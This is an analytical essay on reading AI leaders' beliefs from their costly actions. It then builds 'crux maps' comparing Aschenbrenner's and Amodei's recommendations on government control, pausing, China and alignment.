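Some actions are better evidence of belief than emails or investor letters, because they would be foolish for anyone who didn't hold the belief. An executive's claim that AI will replace most office workers within three years is weak evidence that she believes it, but the evidence is stronger if she has also refused to renew the lease on her own company's offices.

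### When an action is evidence

A costly action is something an author does or gives up that would make little sense without a particular belief. The author must lose more by it if the belief is false than if it is true, after subtracting whatever they get in return.

Suppose an engineer would have to give up $500,000 in pay to campaign for AI safety laws. She values the campaign at $2 million if AI is dangerous and at nothing if it isn't. She should resign only if she puts the chance of danger above 25 percent, because at 25 percent the campaign's expected value to her equals the pay she would lose.

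More generally, let p be the probability she gives to the belief, V what the action is worth to her if the belief is true, c what it costs, and s whatever she gains either way, such as publicity. She will act if pV + s is greater than c, so anyone who sees her act can infer that

p > (c − s)/V.

Side benefits can ruin the inference. If the engineer has a $400,000 contract for a book about her resignation, she should leave at any probability above 5 percent. If the contract is worth more than $500,000, she should leave whatever she believes.

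Observers also can't see how much a person values what is at stake. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations might resign over a 2 percent chance of disaster, while a colleague who puts the chance at 60 percent stays. Actions reflect values as well as beliefs, so staying in a job is weak evidence that a person isn't worried.

Three questions help to judge a particular action.

- Who pays? If the cost falls on shareholders or clients, it reveals less about the person who made the decision.
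- Can the author reverse it? A commitment that the author can cancel next month hasn't cost much yet.
- Would a cynic do the same? The analyst imagines someone with the same job and the same rewards who doesn't hold the belief, and estimates how likely that person would be to act the same way.

The analyst should also write down which belief the action is supposed to support, because people often treat a sacrifice made for one belief as proof of another.

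### The charge that warnings are marketing

Many critics think even a cynic running an AI company would warn of catastrophe, because the warnings advertise a powerful product or help companies get rules that shut out their rivals. Getting such rules is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

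Sacks made the charge more specific in July 2026, when he objected to labeling Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify, as products of intellectual property theft. He said the label would scare off the American startups that build on these models. He added that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026).

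In September, after Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He said they were the frontier, so they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to build it. He objected to their wanting, in return, an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and a government approval process that would override product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

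This is a good argument because it is based on what the companies request rather than on their rhetoric. Someone who only wanted to slow down wouldn't need an approval process that small competitors might struggle to get through. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind, so a sincere executive would also want rules that bind everyone. The companies' refusal to take Sacks's advice therefore fits both readings.

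In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, the academic critics Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collect a longer list of benefits from other people's work. Talk of extinction makes a company's technology sound sophisticated, attracts recruits and investors, and gives executives influence over regulators. It can lead to red tape that large companies can afford and small ones can't. It also lets a company call for regulation of some future machine while avoiding questions about copyright, surveillance and the products it sells today.

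Even if all of this is true, it doesn't settle what the executives believe. A company can profit from a warning that its executives gave for other reasons, and executives who give a warning for profit can still believe it.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years criticizing the manifestos of technology executives, avoids this mistake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he says he thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to Amodei's commercial ambitions, since Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". He thinks all the proposals in Amodei's September essay benefit Anthropic, because they would make its rivals adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He also expects Amodei to revise the proposals if they get in the way. He concludes that governments shouldn't let even a well-meaning industry design its own oversight.

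Karpf's conclusion doesn't depend on whether Amodei is sincere. A lawmaker deciding how much power to give Anthropic can accept Karpf's whole argument, and so can an analyst who records fear of AI as one of Amodei's beliefs.

### Who warns and who doesn't

If talk of extinction were good for business, we would expect most technology executives to do it. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked this for The Obsolete Newsletter in December 2024. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could cause human extinction. But among the heads of the largest technology companies, Lovely found that only Elon Musk had said so explicitly.

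The others mostly dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos thought the idea overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia had risen in value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years, compared AI to a microwave oven. Sundar Pichai of Google did mention that humanity might lose control of AI, but in a part of a television interview that few people saw.

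Zuckerberg also acted on his view. Lovely cites a book in which the reporter Cade Metz writes that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world, and he evidently expected the warnings to hurt him in some way.

The survey is strong evidence against the idea that the whole industry invented the danger as a sales pitch. It is weaker evidence about the AI labs, because their interests differ from those of the giants. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone building AI and would lose sales if they all slowed down, but a leading lab might gain from rules that kept rivals from overtaking it. So a supporter of the capture theory could expect the pattern that Lovely found.

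Lovely's evidence on how the labs changed is harder for that theory to explain. Altman and Amodei sounded more cheerful by 2024, when their companies had grown and had more to gain from keeping rivals out. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill. Lovely thinks executives came to fear regulation more than they needed frightening stories. But a reader suggested in the comments that Altman had talked up the danger to win support for OpenAI and dropped the subject once doing so was more useful. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, though he guessed that Altman had believed his own warnings in 2015.

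The pattern changed again in 2026, when Amodei's warnings grew louder while, by Karpf's account, Anthropic was winning the race. That would fit either a company trying to lock in a lead or someone who saw the danger getting closer, so the timing doesn't favor either explanation much.

A philosophical analysis also casts doubt on whether frightening people would work as a business strategy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. One of its premises is that such talk has four effects:

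- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion toward the future.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that fear of extinction was the reason. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They point out that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played risks down. They also think a company that deliberately frightened lawmakers would be taking a large risk, because lawmakers might impose strict rules on its current products.

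Swoboda and his colleagues examined effects, but a company might try a strategy that doesn't work. One of them also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Still, their argument shifts the burden of proof onto people who say that warnings are marketing, who should be able to show that the warnings help sell something.

### Scoring five actions

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for the sake of its mission. This claim is weak evidence until someone identifies the decisions and estimates what Anthropic gave up. The table does this roughly for three decisions by Anthropic and two by individuals.

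| Action | Who pays | Can the author reverse it? | Would a cynic do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner starts an AI investment fund | His clients, and he himself | He can sell most holdings quickly | Quite possibly |
| Anthropic sells shares while urging a slowdown | Nobody obvious | No | Yes |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | The company | Only in part | Probably not |
| Anthropic lets in outside evaluators | The company, a little | Yes | Yes |
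| Kokotajlo leaves OpenAI and won't sign its exit agreement | He himself | Not by his own choice | Very unlikely |

#### Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner raised about $225 million from backers including Stripe's founders, the Collison brothers. He invested it in companies that supply the AI boom, such as data center operators, memory chip makers and power companies, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*. The fund grew to more than $20 billion, reportedly with about four dollars of holdings for every dollar of its investors' money. At that ratio, investors lose about two-thirds of their money if the holdings fall 17 percent. AI stocks fell in July 2026, and the fund lost about two-thirds of its value in a month.

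Nobody takes that much risk on AI while privately thinking it is a fad, unless they expect to sell before everyone else. But the fund is poor evidence that Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence by 2030. Someone who expected only heavy spending on data centers, or only excitement among other investors, would have bought the same stocks. If a person who expected superintelligence would make such a bet with probability 0.3, and a person who expected only a spending boom would make it with probability 0.2, an analyst who considered the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of the first from 50 to 60 percent.

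His clients also bore much of the risk. Hedge fund managers usually take a share of the profits and don't refund losses, which encourages large bets whatever the manager believes. But the collapse also wiped out his own paper fortune, so he had something at stake too.

Aschenbrenner stuck to his forecast afterwards. In a letter dated November 24, he told investors to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. The fund had lost 65 percent in the third quarter but was up 88.5 percent for the year through September, so his investors hadn't lost everything. He also had a reason to sound confident, because the fund held an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic and he was thinking of raising more money in 2027, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which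 cites the Financial Times.

The Anthropic stake also suggests that he doesn't expect the government to seize the labs outright, since an investor who did would hardly want $5 billion of one. This is consistent with his forecast of a government project to build superintelligence, because he modeled that project on the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, which has shareholders. The stake doesn't show whether he worries more about China or about losing control of AI.

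Actions that somebody else forced on the author should count for very little. The fund sold most of its public holdings to the investment firm Citadel because it had to repay its lenders, so the sale isn't a sign that Aschenbrenner had changed his mind. He also stopped borrowing, but JPMorgan had withdrawn its credit, and by November he was reportedly talking to brokers about borrowing again, so the pause is weak evidence that he had lost confidence.

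#### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, two months after Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

Karpf is right that someone who thought this money would greatly raise the chance of disaster would have tried to delay the sale, so the sale is evidence that Amodei doesn't think that. But it is almost no evidence about whether he thinks AI is dangerous. He holds that responsible practices spread faster when the company that follows them is in the lead, and he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Someone who believed this would want the money, and so would someone who only wanted to be rich.

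Who received the money is slightly more informative. The company itself sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. At $83 a share, the company received about $79 billion and existing holders roughly $2 billion. Insiders who thought the business was about to collapse would have wanted to sell more, though buyers might have objected, and insiders can usually sell later. At most, this suggests that insiders believe in the company's future, which they could do whether or not they fear AI.

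#### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

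Of the company's three actions, this refusal is the best evidence that it cares about these limits. The company lost a very large customer and kept fighting after the cost was clear. A company hoping for favors from regulators would also try to avoid a public quarrel with the president. If a company that cared about these limits would refuse with probability 0.5, and one that didn't would refuse with probability 0.15, an analyst who was 50 percent confident that the company cared should become 77 percent confident.

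Some less flattering explanations are still possible. Anthropic's researchers might have left if it had given in, and researchers are expensive to replace. Civilian customers may like a company that stands up to the Pentagon. Anthropic's leaders may also have underestimated the government's reaction. If these reasons raise the 0.15 to 0.3, the estimate falls to about 63 percent.

Even the higher figure is evidence only of a belief about surveillance and weapons. Many civil liberties lawyers support those limits without expecting AI to threaten humanity, and a company could do the same.

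#### Outside evaluators

The outside evaluators whom Amodei promised in September to admit had started work by November.

Karpf doubts that Anthropic's evaluators can stay independent. He writes that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation. He says the company advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and that evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for them. If Anthropic's own funders pay the evaluators equally well, he argues, they aren't independent either. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take back. Sacks has also questioned METR's independence.

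A cynic would therefore probably accept evaluators, since they might head off stricter rules and the company could later ask them to leave. But evaluators are riskier for a company with something to hide. Letting them in is therefore modest evidence, like a promise in a prospectus, that Anthropic's leaders believe their own account of the company's safety practices, though not that they fear extinction. The evidence would be stronger if somebody else paid the evaluators, if they could publish without permission, and if Anthropic had signed a contract it couldn't cancel.

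#### Resignations

Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. The company's exit agreement barred staff who left from criticizing it, and those who refused to sign could lose stock they had already earned. He refused, and said the stock made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After reporters exposed the agreements in May, OpenAI said it wouldn't take anyone's stock away.

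Kokotajlo got to keep the stock, but his refusal should be judged by what he expected at the time. Someone who didn't distrust OpenAI would have had very little reason to risk so much. But he may have been defending his right to speak as much as acting on a forecast, and he might have refused even if he thought superintelligence was decades away. His refusal is therefore excellent evidence that he distrusted OpenAI, but only moderate evidence of his timelines.

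Other people gave up less by resigning, or gave up an amount that outsiders can't determine. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 because, as Swoboda and colleagues note, he was worried about the dangers of AI, and because he wanted to speak freely about them. He was 75 and might soon have retired anyway. Coxon left Anthropic ten weeks before its shares began trading. How much he gave up depends on how much of his stock he was entitled to keep.

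### Why profiting from a belief doesn't make it insincere

Suppose a woman comes to believe that a river will flood the valley where she lives. She buys land on the hill and warns her neighbors. If they believe her, the price of her land goes up. Buying the land was one of the most sensible things she could have done if she expected a flood, so the purchase doesn't show that she invented the flood to sell land, though a suspicious neighbor might think so. It would be more suspicious if she had warned them and then bought a house by the river.

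Aschenbrenner is in much the same position. An investor who bets on a forecast has a reason to believe it, since otherwise the bet would be foolish, and a reason to spread it. The bet is evidence of what he believed when he made it. His later statements are weaker evidence, because he would want other people to share the forecast even if he had begun to doubt it. His later trades are therefore better evidence than his letters. If he kept predicting superintelligence in 2028 while quietly selling everything that depended on it, that would be a real sign of insincerity.

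The same reasoning applies to the critics. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and people in his business could lose money if AI startups needed government approval. He may still be convinced that requiring approval would be a mistake, and he may have invested in startups partly because he thinks lightly regulated markets work best.

### Readings that no action could refute

A determined cynic or admirer can explain everything Anthropic has done. The cynic can say that it sold shares out of greed, refused the Pentagon to improve its image, and admitted evaluators to keep real inspectors away. The cynic can also dismiss its leaders' warnings of catastrophe as advertising and their optimism as a way to soothe regulators. The admirer can say that every commercial success keeps a responsible company in the lead, and that every sacrifice proves the company is responsible. Karpf remarks that nobody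 can read Amodei's essay neutrally, because readers who trust him see responsible leadership in it and readers who don't trust him see more salesmanship.

As with a suspicious reading of a text, the remedy is to decide in advance what would count against each view. A cynic should be surprised if Anthropic kept the evaluators on after they published something damaging, or held back a finished model for months after a rival released an equally good one. An admirer should be surprised if the company's lobbyists quietly tried to weaken the speed limits Amodei has proposed. An analyst who can't name any such event for their own view should give less weight to the evidence they think supports it.

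### One decision, many people

Companies act through compromises, so an action may not match what any one person in the company believes. Amodei could have wanted to postpone the share sale and given way to colleagues, to investors who wanted their money back, or to staff who had waited years to sell their stock. He could equally have been the sale's strongest supporter. Some people who backed refusing the Pentagon's terms may have been concerned about surveillance, and others about losing engineers. The public record doesn't show who argued for what.

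It is safer to attribute such decisions to "Anthropic" and leave the entry for Amodei blank until there is evidence of his part in them, such as minutes, testimony or a colleague's account. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign can be attributed to him personally, because he decided alone and expected to bear most of the loss himself.

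## Turn the readings into a crux map

The texts, private records and actions examined so far are evidence of what an author believes. To build a crux map, the analyst also has to ask, for each belief, what the author would recommend without it.

### Drawing up the map

1. Write the recommendation in one sentence. If the plan makes several requests, make a separate map for each, because a belief may matter to one and not to another.
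2. List the stated premises, one to a row. "China is close behind and would misuse AI" is two beliefs, and the author could lose one and keep the other.
3. Add a row for each belief that the author never states but the recommendation needs.
4. For each row, suppose the author became convinced that the belief was false and changed no other belief. Write down what they would then recommend.
5. Rate the evidence that the author holds the belief as strong, moderate or weak, using the likelihood ratios from the earlier steps.
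6. Mark the row as a probable crux, a premise offered for the reader's sake, or unknown.
7. Beside the mark, write what would overturn it.

A row is a probable crux if the author probably holds the belief and the recommendation probably depends on it. A premise is offered for the reader's sake if the recommendation would hold without it and the intended readers have an obvious use for it. The 10 percent chance of extinction in the paper by Scher and colleagues is an example. An author may fully believe such a premise even so. Every other row is unknown, and a careful reader will usually have several of these.

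The third step is the hardest, because the analyst is looking for a belief the plan doesn't state. One way to find it is to ask how a reasonable person could accept every stated premise and still reject the recommendation. For example, Christiano argued in November 2026 that AI labs should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while the labs were still building it. The podcaster who interviewed him summarizes the argument in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. Aschenbrenner also fears Chinese theft, but he wants the government to take over, because he thinks a private company probably can't withstand the full force of Chinese espionage. Christiano's pause makes most sense if the labs can eventually make themselves secure, perhaps with help. A map of his proposal needs a row for that belief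 about the labs, because otherwise the two men would seem to have the same crux and the map wouldn't show why their plans differ.

### Measuring a crux

Suppose an author recommends slowing AI down, and an analyst estimates how likely the author would be to still support a slowdown if she changed one belief at a time. The numbers are invented.

| Belief | Support if she thinks it true | Support if she thinks it false | Gap |
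|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| China is a threat | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

The first gap is ten times the second, and that would still be true if she had written forty pages about China and two about alignment.

The analyst can check her estimates against each other, because her overall support for a slowdown has to be the same in both rows. If she gives a 56 percent chance that alignment is hard, her overall support is 0.56 × 80 + 0.44 × 30, or 58 percent. If she gives a 60 percent chance that China is a threat, the second row also comes to 58 percent. If the two totals differed, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

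A second measure is how much her support would move, on average, if somebody settled the question. Let p be the probability she gives to the belief and d the gap. Her support rises by (1 − p)d if the belief proves true and falls by pd if it proves false. The average size of the change is therefore 2p(1 − p)d, which is about 25 points for alignment and 2.4 for China.

The two measures can give different results. If she were 98 percent sure that alignment is hard, the gap would still be 50 points, but the average change would be only 2, because an answer would almost certainly confirm what she already thought. The gap is the better measure for a crux map, because the map is meant to explain her recommendation. The average change is more useful for deciding which question to research.

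The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) applied measures of the second kind to real disagreements about AI. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Half were "concerned" experts, whose median forecast was a 25 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other half were "skeptics", mostly people with outstanding forecasting records, whose median was 0.1 percent. Participants read, argued and looked for the questions whose answers would change their forecasts the most, mostly questions that would be answered by 2030. FRI scored each question by its "value of information", roughly how much the answer should change one person's forecast, and its "value of discrimination", roughly how much closer it should bring two people's forecasts.

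The participants ended almost as far apart as they began, at 20 percent and 0.12 percent. One of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 points separating a typical pair. Popular topics, such as AI's effects on the economy in the next few years, were not strong cruxes, so how often people discuss a topic is a poor guide to how strong a crux it is.

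The groups also had different cruxes. The concerned experts would have changed their forecasts most after learning how alignment research turned out, while the skeptics would have changed theirs most after seeing lethal new technologies or an AI that sought power in harmful ways. An analyst comparing two authors should be open to finding two cruxes, each of which matters to only one author, rather than a single shared one.

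The study was small, and its concerned experts came through referrals from the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Participants also had to predict how they would react to future news, which people may do badly. But they gave their own numbers. Somebody mapping an essay has to guess the author's numbers, so they should treat a 50-point gap as large and a 5-point gap as small, and not rely on the exact figures.

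FRI measured what would change people's forecasts, but a crux map is about recommendations, which can stay the same when forecasts differ. In another November 2026 interview, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil gave it about 20 percent. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they agreed that either figure was high enough for the world to need a proper plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a treaty might be necessary, so the difference in their forecasts wasn't a crux for either recommendation.

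### When several reasons are each enough

Removing one belief at a time can give a misleading result. Suppose an author has three reasons for a recommendation, any one of which would be enough, and gives each an independent 70 percent chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 97 percent. Refuting any one reason lowers that only to 91 percent, so an analyst who removes them one at a time would conclude that nothing supports the recommendation, even though all three reasons do.

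This recommendation is overdetermined, and the remedy is to remove beliefs in pairs and then all together. With two reasons gone, the author's confidence falls to 70 percent, and with all three gone it collapses. If the author had needed all three reasons, confidence would have started at 34 percent, and refuting any one of them would have reduced it to zero. A list of three arguments looks the same in both cases, so the analyst has to work out whether the author needs all three or only one.

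Other recommendations have few cruxes by design. One example is a 2026 RAND paper on how the United States should approach superintelligence. As Clark (2026) describes it in *Import AI 473*, the paper argues that nobody knows which strategy is best, so the country should pay to keep its options open, for instance by developing ways to verify agreements it may never sign. Only very decisive news about alignment or China would overturn this recommendation. Its main crux is the uncertainty about strategy, because someone who already knew the best strategy would have little reason to pay for the alternatives.

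### China, speed and alignment in *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner makes two recommendations that need separate maps. He wants the government, not private companies, to be in charge of building superintelligence, and he wants America to press on without a pause. The arms race with China probably matters much more to the second recommendation than to the first, though readers sometimes take it to be the crux of the whole series.

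| Belief | Government in charge | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| China is a dangerous rival | Offered for the reader's sake | Probable crux |
| AGI will arrive by about 2027 | Offered for the reader's sake | Offered for the reader's sake |
| AGI will become superintelligence within a year or so | Probable crux | Unknown |
| Alignment is solvable | Unknown | Probable crux |
| An American crash program won't cause the race it is meant to win (never stated) | Unknown | Unknown |

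The case for a government project in *Situational Awareness* rests on more arguments than it needs, and Aschenbrenner nearly says so when he writes that security alone is, in some sense, "sufficient to necessitate the government project". His security argument is mostly about Chinese spies, but he also worries about theft by North Korea and other states. Two more of his arguments don't involve foreign countries. He thinks the head of a private lab with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government, and he doesn't trust startups under commercial pressure to make life-or-death decisions about safety. He would still have these reasons for a government project if China gave up AI.

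He names one condition under which he might accept something milder. He writes that regulation "may be appropriate in worlds in which AI develops more slowly". He rejects it because he expects a year in which the situation changes every week, too fast for an agency that spends years on evaluations and standards. The speed of AI development is therefore a better candidate for a crux than anything he says about China.

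The speed is easy to confuse with the date. If AGI arrived in 2035 and became superintelligence within a year, Aschenbrenner would presumably want the same project, only later. So the date is probably not a crux for him, even though he seems to believe it, and its main role is to give readers a reason to hurry. The evidence that he expects AI to advance very soon is good, and includes his fund's bets and his letter to investors. ponder's *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I* also quotes him as saying that 2027 will be the last year in which anything "still feels a little normal".

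China is more important to his rejection of a pause. *Situational Awareness* argues that a two-year lead over China, unlike a two-month one, would leave time to deal with safety, and that the United States may need to delay by six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. By this reasoning, a country without rivals could delay for as long as it liked. He also writes that America must lead and so "can't simply 'pause'", and most of that argument depends on China.

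His belief that alignment is solvable matters too, because a lead is useless if no amount of extra time would make superintelligence safe. The evidence that he believes this is fairly strong. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he says that he spent a year working on the problem at OpenAI and had already argued at length against pessimists and against a pause. He also admits that his plan to muddle through is "in some sense" terrible, which someone only trying to reassure readers would have left out. But his history of opposing a pause suggests that he may have reasons for opposing one that are unrelated to China, so China is only a probable crux.

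His choice of audience left open whether he mainly fears China or losing control of AI. A footnote in the same chapter helps answer this. He writes that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". He is most worried about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and unknown dangers, and adds that authoritarian rulers might use superintelligence to stay in power for billions of years. Many readers of a chapter on alignment would have preferred to hear that misalignment was the biggest danger, so his ranking deserves some extra weight.

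Neither page counts nor his dramatic phrases would have revealed any of this. In the PDF, Aschenbrenner (2024) gives 21 pages to the alignment chapter and 15 each to the chapters on China and the government project. In the alignment chapter, he says the intelligence explosion is what keeps him up at night, but in *Lock Down the Labs* the scenario that most keeps him up is China stealing an automated AI researcher just before the explosion. The two fears suit different readers, but both depend on AI improving extremely fast.

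The table needs its last row because someone could agree with Aschenbrenner about everything else and still think a trillion-dollar American program would frighten China into starting its own. He expects China to make an all-out effort anyway, once it sees what AI can do. He doesn't discuss whether the American program would make that effort bigger or earlier, so an analyst can't tell how he would respond to evidence that it would.

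### Pausing and stopping in Amodei's November 2026 essay

When Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. All three mainly explain why a pause would be undesirable. His reasons for thinking it infeasible appear elsewhere, such as in an earlier interview where he said that America's adversaries would carry on regardless and that trillions of dollars of capital were lined up against even slight restraint.

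Suppose a critic spends a year designing a treaty and shows that the United States and China could verify each other's compliance. That would answer the claim that a pause is infeasible and weaken the argument about authoritarian states, since they would be pausing too. But Amodei would still expect AI to bring benefits and believe that people can build it safely, so he need not change his recommendation. The table gives invented probabilities that he would call for a pause in each case.

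| | He thinks a pause undesirable | He thinks a pause desirable |
|---|---|---|
| He thinks it infeasible | 2% | 20% |
| He thinks it feasible | 10% | 85% |

He has two reasons to oppose a pause, and either would be enough on its own. Changing his mind about feasibility alone raises the chance that he would support one from 2 to 10 percent, while changing his mind about both cruxes raises it to 85 percent. Karnofsky was in the top right cell in 2023, when he wanted a pause but settled for a second-best proposal. So two people who both decline to campaign for a pause can respond very differently to the critic's treaty.

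An analyst also has to define "pause". In September, Amodei wrote that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The press described Favaro and Clark's June post as urging a pause, but the passage that Quartz (2026) quotes says only that it would be good for the world "to have the option" to slow down or pause temporarily. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, they also set the demanding condition that several leading labs in several countries agree. Someone can want the option to pause without wanting to use it, so the June post doesn't contradict the November essay, though Favaro and Clark do sound more open to a pause than Amodei.

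#### The declared crux

In the same sentence, Amodei adds in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI can't be built safely. This is a declared crux, because he names both the belief and what Anthropic would do without it. He also implies that this belief matters more to the company's decision than the race does, since stopping might well let authoritarian states build AI first, which he says must not happen.

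The promise would be easier to test, and therefore more informative, if Amodei said what evidence would persuade him, who would judge it and how soon Anthropic would act. "Possible" is also a low bar, because a researcher could believe for decades that a solution exists and nobody has found it. Hubinger thinks Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but doing so could still be possible. The analyst should mark the belief as a probable crux for Anthropic's participation and note that ordinary bad news may never change it. If models kept deceiving their testers for two years despite every known remedy, and Anthropic continued without explaining why it was still hopeful, the analyst should no longer mark the belief as a probable crux.

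#### What the company does alone

The essay also gives a rough measure of another crux, whether rivals will slow down too. Häggström (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei has 60 to 90 days in mind for the law. Amodei would therefore accept a wait four to six times as long if everyone else had to do the same. Safety matters equally in both cases, so the difference is probably due to his fear of falling behind, though the company also calls the 14 days an experiment and could extend them.

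Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists other steps Anthropic has taken alone. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved or began moving well over 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and held back general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. These steps are better evidence than the essay is that Amodei thinks extra time is useful. They may not have cost shareholders much, since the stock rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

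Häggström, a critic who wants AI companies to stop immediately, thinks the offer is absurdly small. He calculates that if six more generations of models remain before humans lose control, waiting 14 days for each would delay that loss by 84 days. His disagreement with Amodei is partly about facts, because he thinks disaster is likely on the present course. But he also holds that anyone on track to destroy the world must take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Evidence about AI may not change this moral principle. When a recommendation depends on values as well as beliefs, a crux map should have rows for both.

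Amodei's plan also depends on the belief that America can slow down this much and stay ahead. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Three waits of 90 days add up to about nine months. America would lose less of its lead than that, because people could keep improving models during each wait, but Amodei still has to believe that export controls or an agreement would keep China from catching up. If he stopped believing this, he would probably want shorter waits, so it is a probable crux for their length.

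### The two plans before and after the correction

An analyst who separates the cruxes from the other premises will see two things differently from someone who only copies both plans' stated premises into a table. The person with the table would conclude that Aschenbrenner wants to race because of China and Amodei wants to slow down because of safety. They would also find that both men reject a pause, and would probably record this as common ground.

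Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree less about speed than they first appear to. Aschenbrenner also wants the leader to slow down once AI is building AI, and to use much of its computing power for alignment if necessary. He mentions this in the middle of a chapter about beating China because he was asking security officials to pay for a lead. Amodei put slowing down in his title because he was asking lawmakers to require it, but he too wants to keep America's lead and its export controls. Part of the remaining difference comes from the two and a half years between the texts. Aschenbrenner expected an intelligence explosion later in the decade, while Amodei thinks AI has already started to speed up its own development.

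They still disagree about who should decide when to slow AI development. Aschenbrenner wants a government project because he thinks regulators would be too slow, and Amodei wants companies to build AI under a regulator. But Amodei's waiting periods are meant to slow the process, and if they worked, they would help create the slower world in which Aschenbrenner said regulation might be appropriate. The main question between them is therefore whether a law can hold back AI that improves itself, which is more specific than whether to race.

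The agreement about a pause, on the other hand, hides different beliefs. The table predicts how each man would respond to the same news.

| News | Aschenbrenner | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China can verify a pause | Loses his main argument against one | Still thinks one undesirable |
| Nobody can make superintelligence safe | Unknown; the case for a lead collapses | Says Anthropic would stop |
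| Regulators keep up with AI that builds AI | Has less need of a government project | Has more reason to support his own plan |

The first row is the most surprising. A working safety treaty would remove more of Aschenbrenner's case than of Amodei's, even though Aschenbrenner sounds much more hostile to China. He objects to such a treaty mainly because it would be easy to break, whereas Amodei already favors talks with China about safety. Aschenbrenner might still oppose a pause, because he is optimistic about alignment.

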